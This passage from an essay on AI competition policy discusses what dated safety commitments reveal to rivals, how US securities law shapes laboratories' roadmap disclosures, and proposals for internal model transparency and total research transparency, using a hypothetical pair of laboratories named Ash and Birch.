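A dated safety goal can reveal a developer's plans for a model. Suppose one developer, Ash, announces that by October it will have safeguards for an AI system that could help experts build biological weapons. Before the announcement, its rival Birch put the chance that Ash would have such a system this year at 50%. If Ash would set this goal 80% of the time when the system is due this year and 20% of the time when it isn't, Birch should raise its estimate to 80%. If Ash prepares safeguards on a fixed calendar, whatever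 it plans to build, Birch's estimate should stay at 50%.

Ash could avoid the inference by promising the safeguards "before any such system is released", without a date, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether the work was late. Ash might do better to publish dates for protections that every future model needs, such as stronger security, and give a regulator the dates for protections against a particular new ability.

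Competitors may already tell each other some of this in private. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* welcomes the agreement but notes that it doesn't appear to cover methods for dealing with the dangers. If it doesn't, the companies would be sharing news of advances, which is the information most likely to make a rival hurry, without the protective methods that would help it be careful.

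### What a listed company can say to investors

Securities law also affects roadmaps, and it matters more as AI companies sell shares to the public. Google's parent company has been listed since 2004, and Anthropic's shares were trading by late November 2026. American law forbids companies from misleading investors about important matters, but it doesn't generally require them to publish their product plans.

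A 1988 Supreme Court case, Basic v. Levinson, illustrates the difference between staying silent and making a false denial. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued because they would have received more by waiting. The court held that even preliminary talks could be important enough to make a false denial illegal. It also said that answering "no comment" generally counts as silence. By the same reasoning, a listed laboratory can refuse to discuss its next model, but falsely denying that it has one to keep a rival calm is a legal risk.

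Companies have more legal protection for forecasts. Under a 1995 statute, a listed company is usually safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if the forecast comes with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors suing can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. This protection doesn't cover statements a company makes in connection with its initial public offering, so a company has the most reason to be careful then.

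Suppose an executive at Ash privately expects to release a model in November. Announcing "September" without qualification could expose Ash to a shareholder lawsuit if its share price later fell on news of the delay. Saying "we are aiming for September, but testing may take longer" would be much safer, even though the executive still expects November. Securities law may therefore make roadmaps vaguer rather than more accurate. It also gives Birch no remedy if a false date led it to rush or slow down, since only people who traded Ash's shares can sue.

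Listing makes some promises of restraint more credible. Shareholders might sue, for example, if Anthropic told investors that it was observing its 14-day wait when its managers knew it wasn't. But rivals also judge such promises by how much the developer gives up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay. The shares had moved a good deal the week before, and his essay contained other news, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. If they did, rivals would have less reason to see it as a sacrifice.

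### Opening the laboratories to each other

Some proposals go beyond disclosing plans to sharing the technology itself. Under "internal model transparency", a laboratory that let its own staff use a new model would have to offer the same model to researchers at competing laboratories. The aim is to reduce the profit from building AI that speeds up AI research. A laboratory with a better coding model can use it to improve everything else it makes, so it guards that advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool.

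Suppose a laboratory, Ash, could build a much better coding model for $5 billion. It would earn $3 billion by selling access, and its own researchers could use the model to gain a lead worth another $4 billion in other products, so Ash should build it. If Ash had to share the model with researchers at a rival, Birch, that lead would disappear, and Ash would spend $5 billion to earn $3 billion. It would do better to wait for Birch to build one. Each laboratory might then spend less on coding models and more on things it didn't have to share.

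The rule would also let safety researchers at other companies examine a model before its public release. One company would find it harder to gain control of the most powerful AI, since its rivals could use each model along the way. A regulator would not have to decide which capabilities were dangerous. If the United States and China both adopted the rule, each would only need to check that the other's laboratories were offering the models their own staff used.

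Even that check would be difficult, because a laboratory could give competitors a weaker version, charge them a prohibitive price, or argue about which companies qualified. If the rule applied only in the United States, Chinese laboratories could keep using their own models in secret. Customers also pay well for coding models. If Ash could earn $6 billion from customers instead of $3 billion, it would build the model even if it had to share it.

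The proposal's author concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall in the short term, because lagging laboratories could catch up. It would also show every laboratory exactly where it stood. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety suffers most when rivals know that they are close, and the rule would bring them closer and let them know it. The rule might still reduce racing if it made a lead worth much less, but the resulting slowdown would have to outweigh the help it gave to those behind.

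*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, goes further and proposes "total research transparency", which would require developers to make every improvement in their methods public immediately. A laboratory could no longer win by keeping a discovery secret, and researchers everywhere could work on making the same systems safe. The plan assumes an international agreement that also controls data centers and AI training.

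Without those controls, publishing everything would probably speed up the race, because AI developers could build on each other's methods, as competitors did in the open contests studied in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. Criminals and governments outside the agreement could use the methods too. Controls on computing power would limit what anyone could do with a published method, but inspectors would still have to find out whether thousands of researchers were holding back their best ideas. A discovery may be a few lines of code or a remark in a meeting, which is much easier to hide than a data center.
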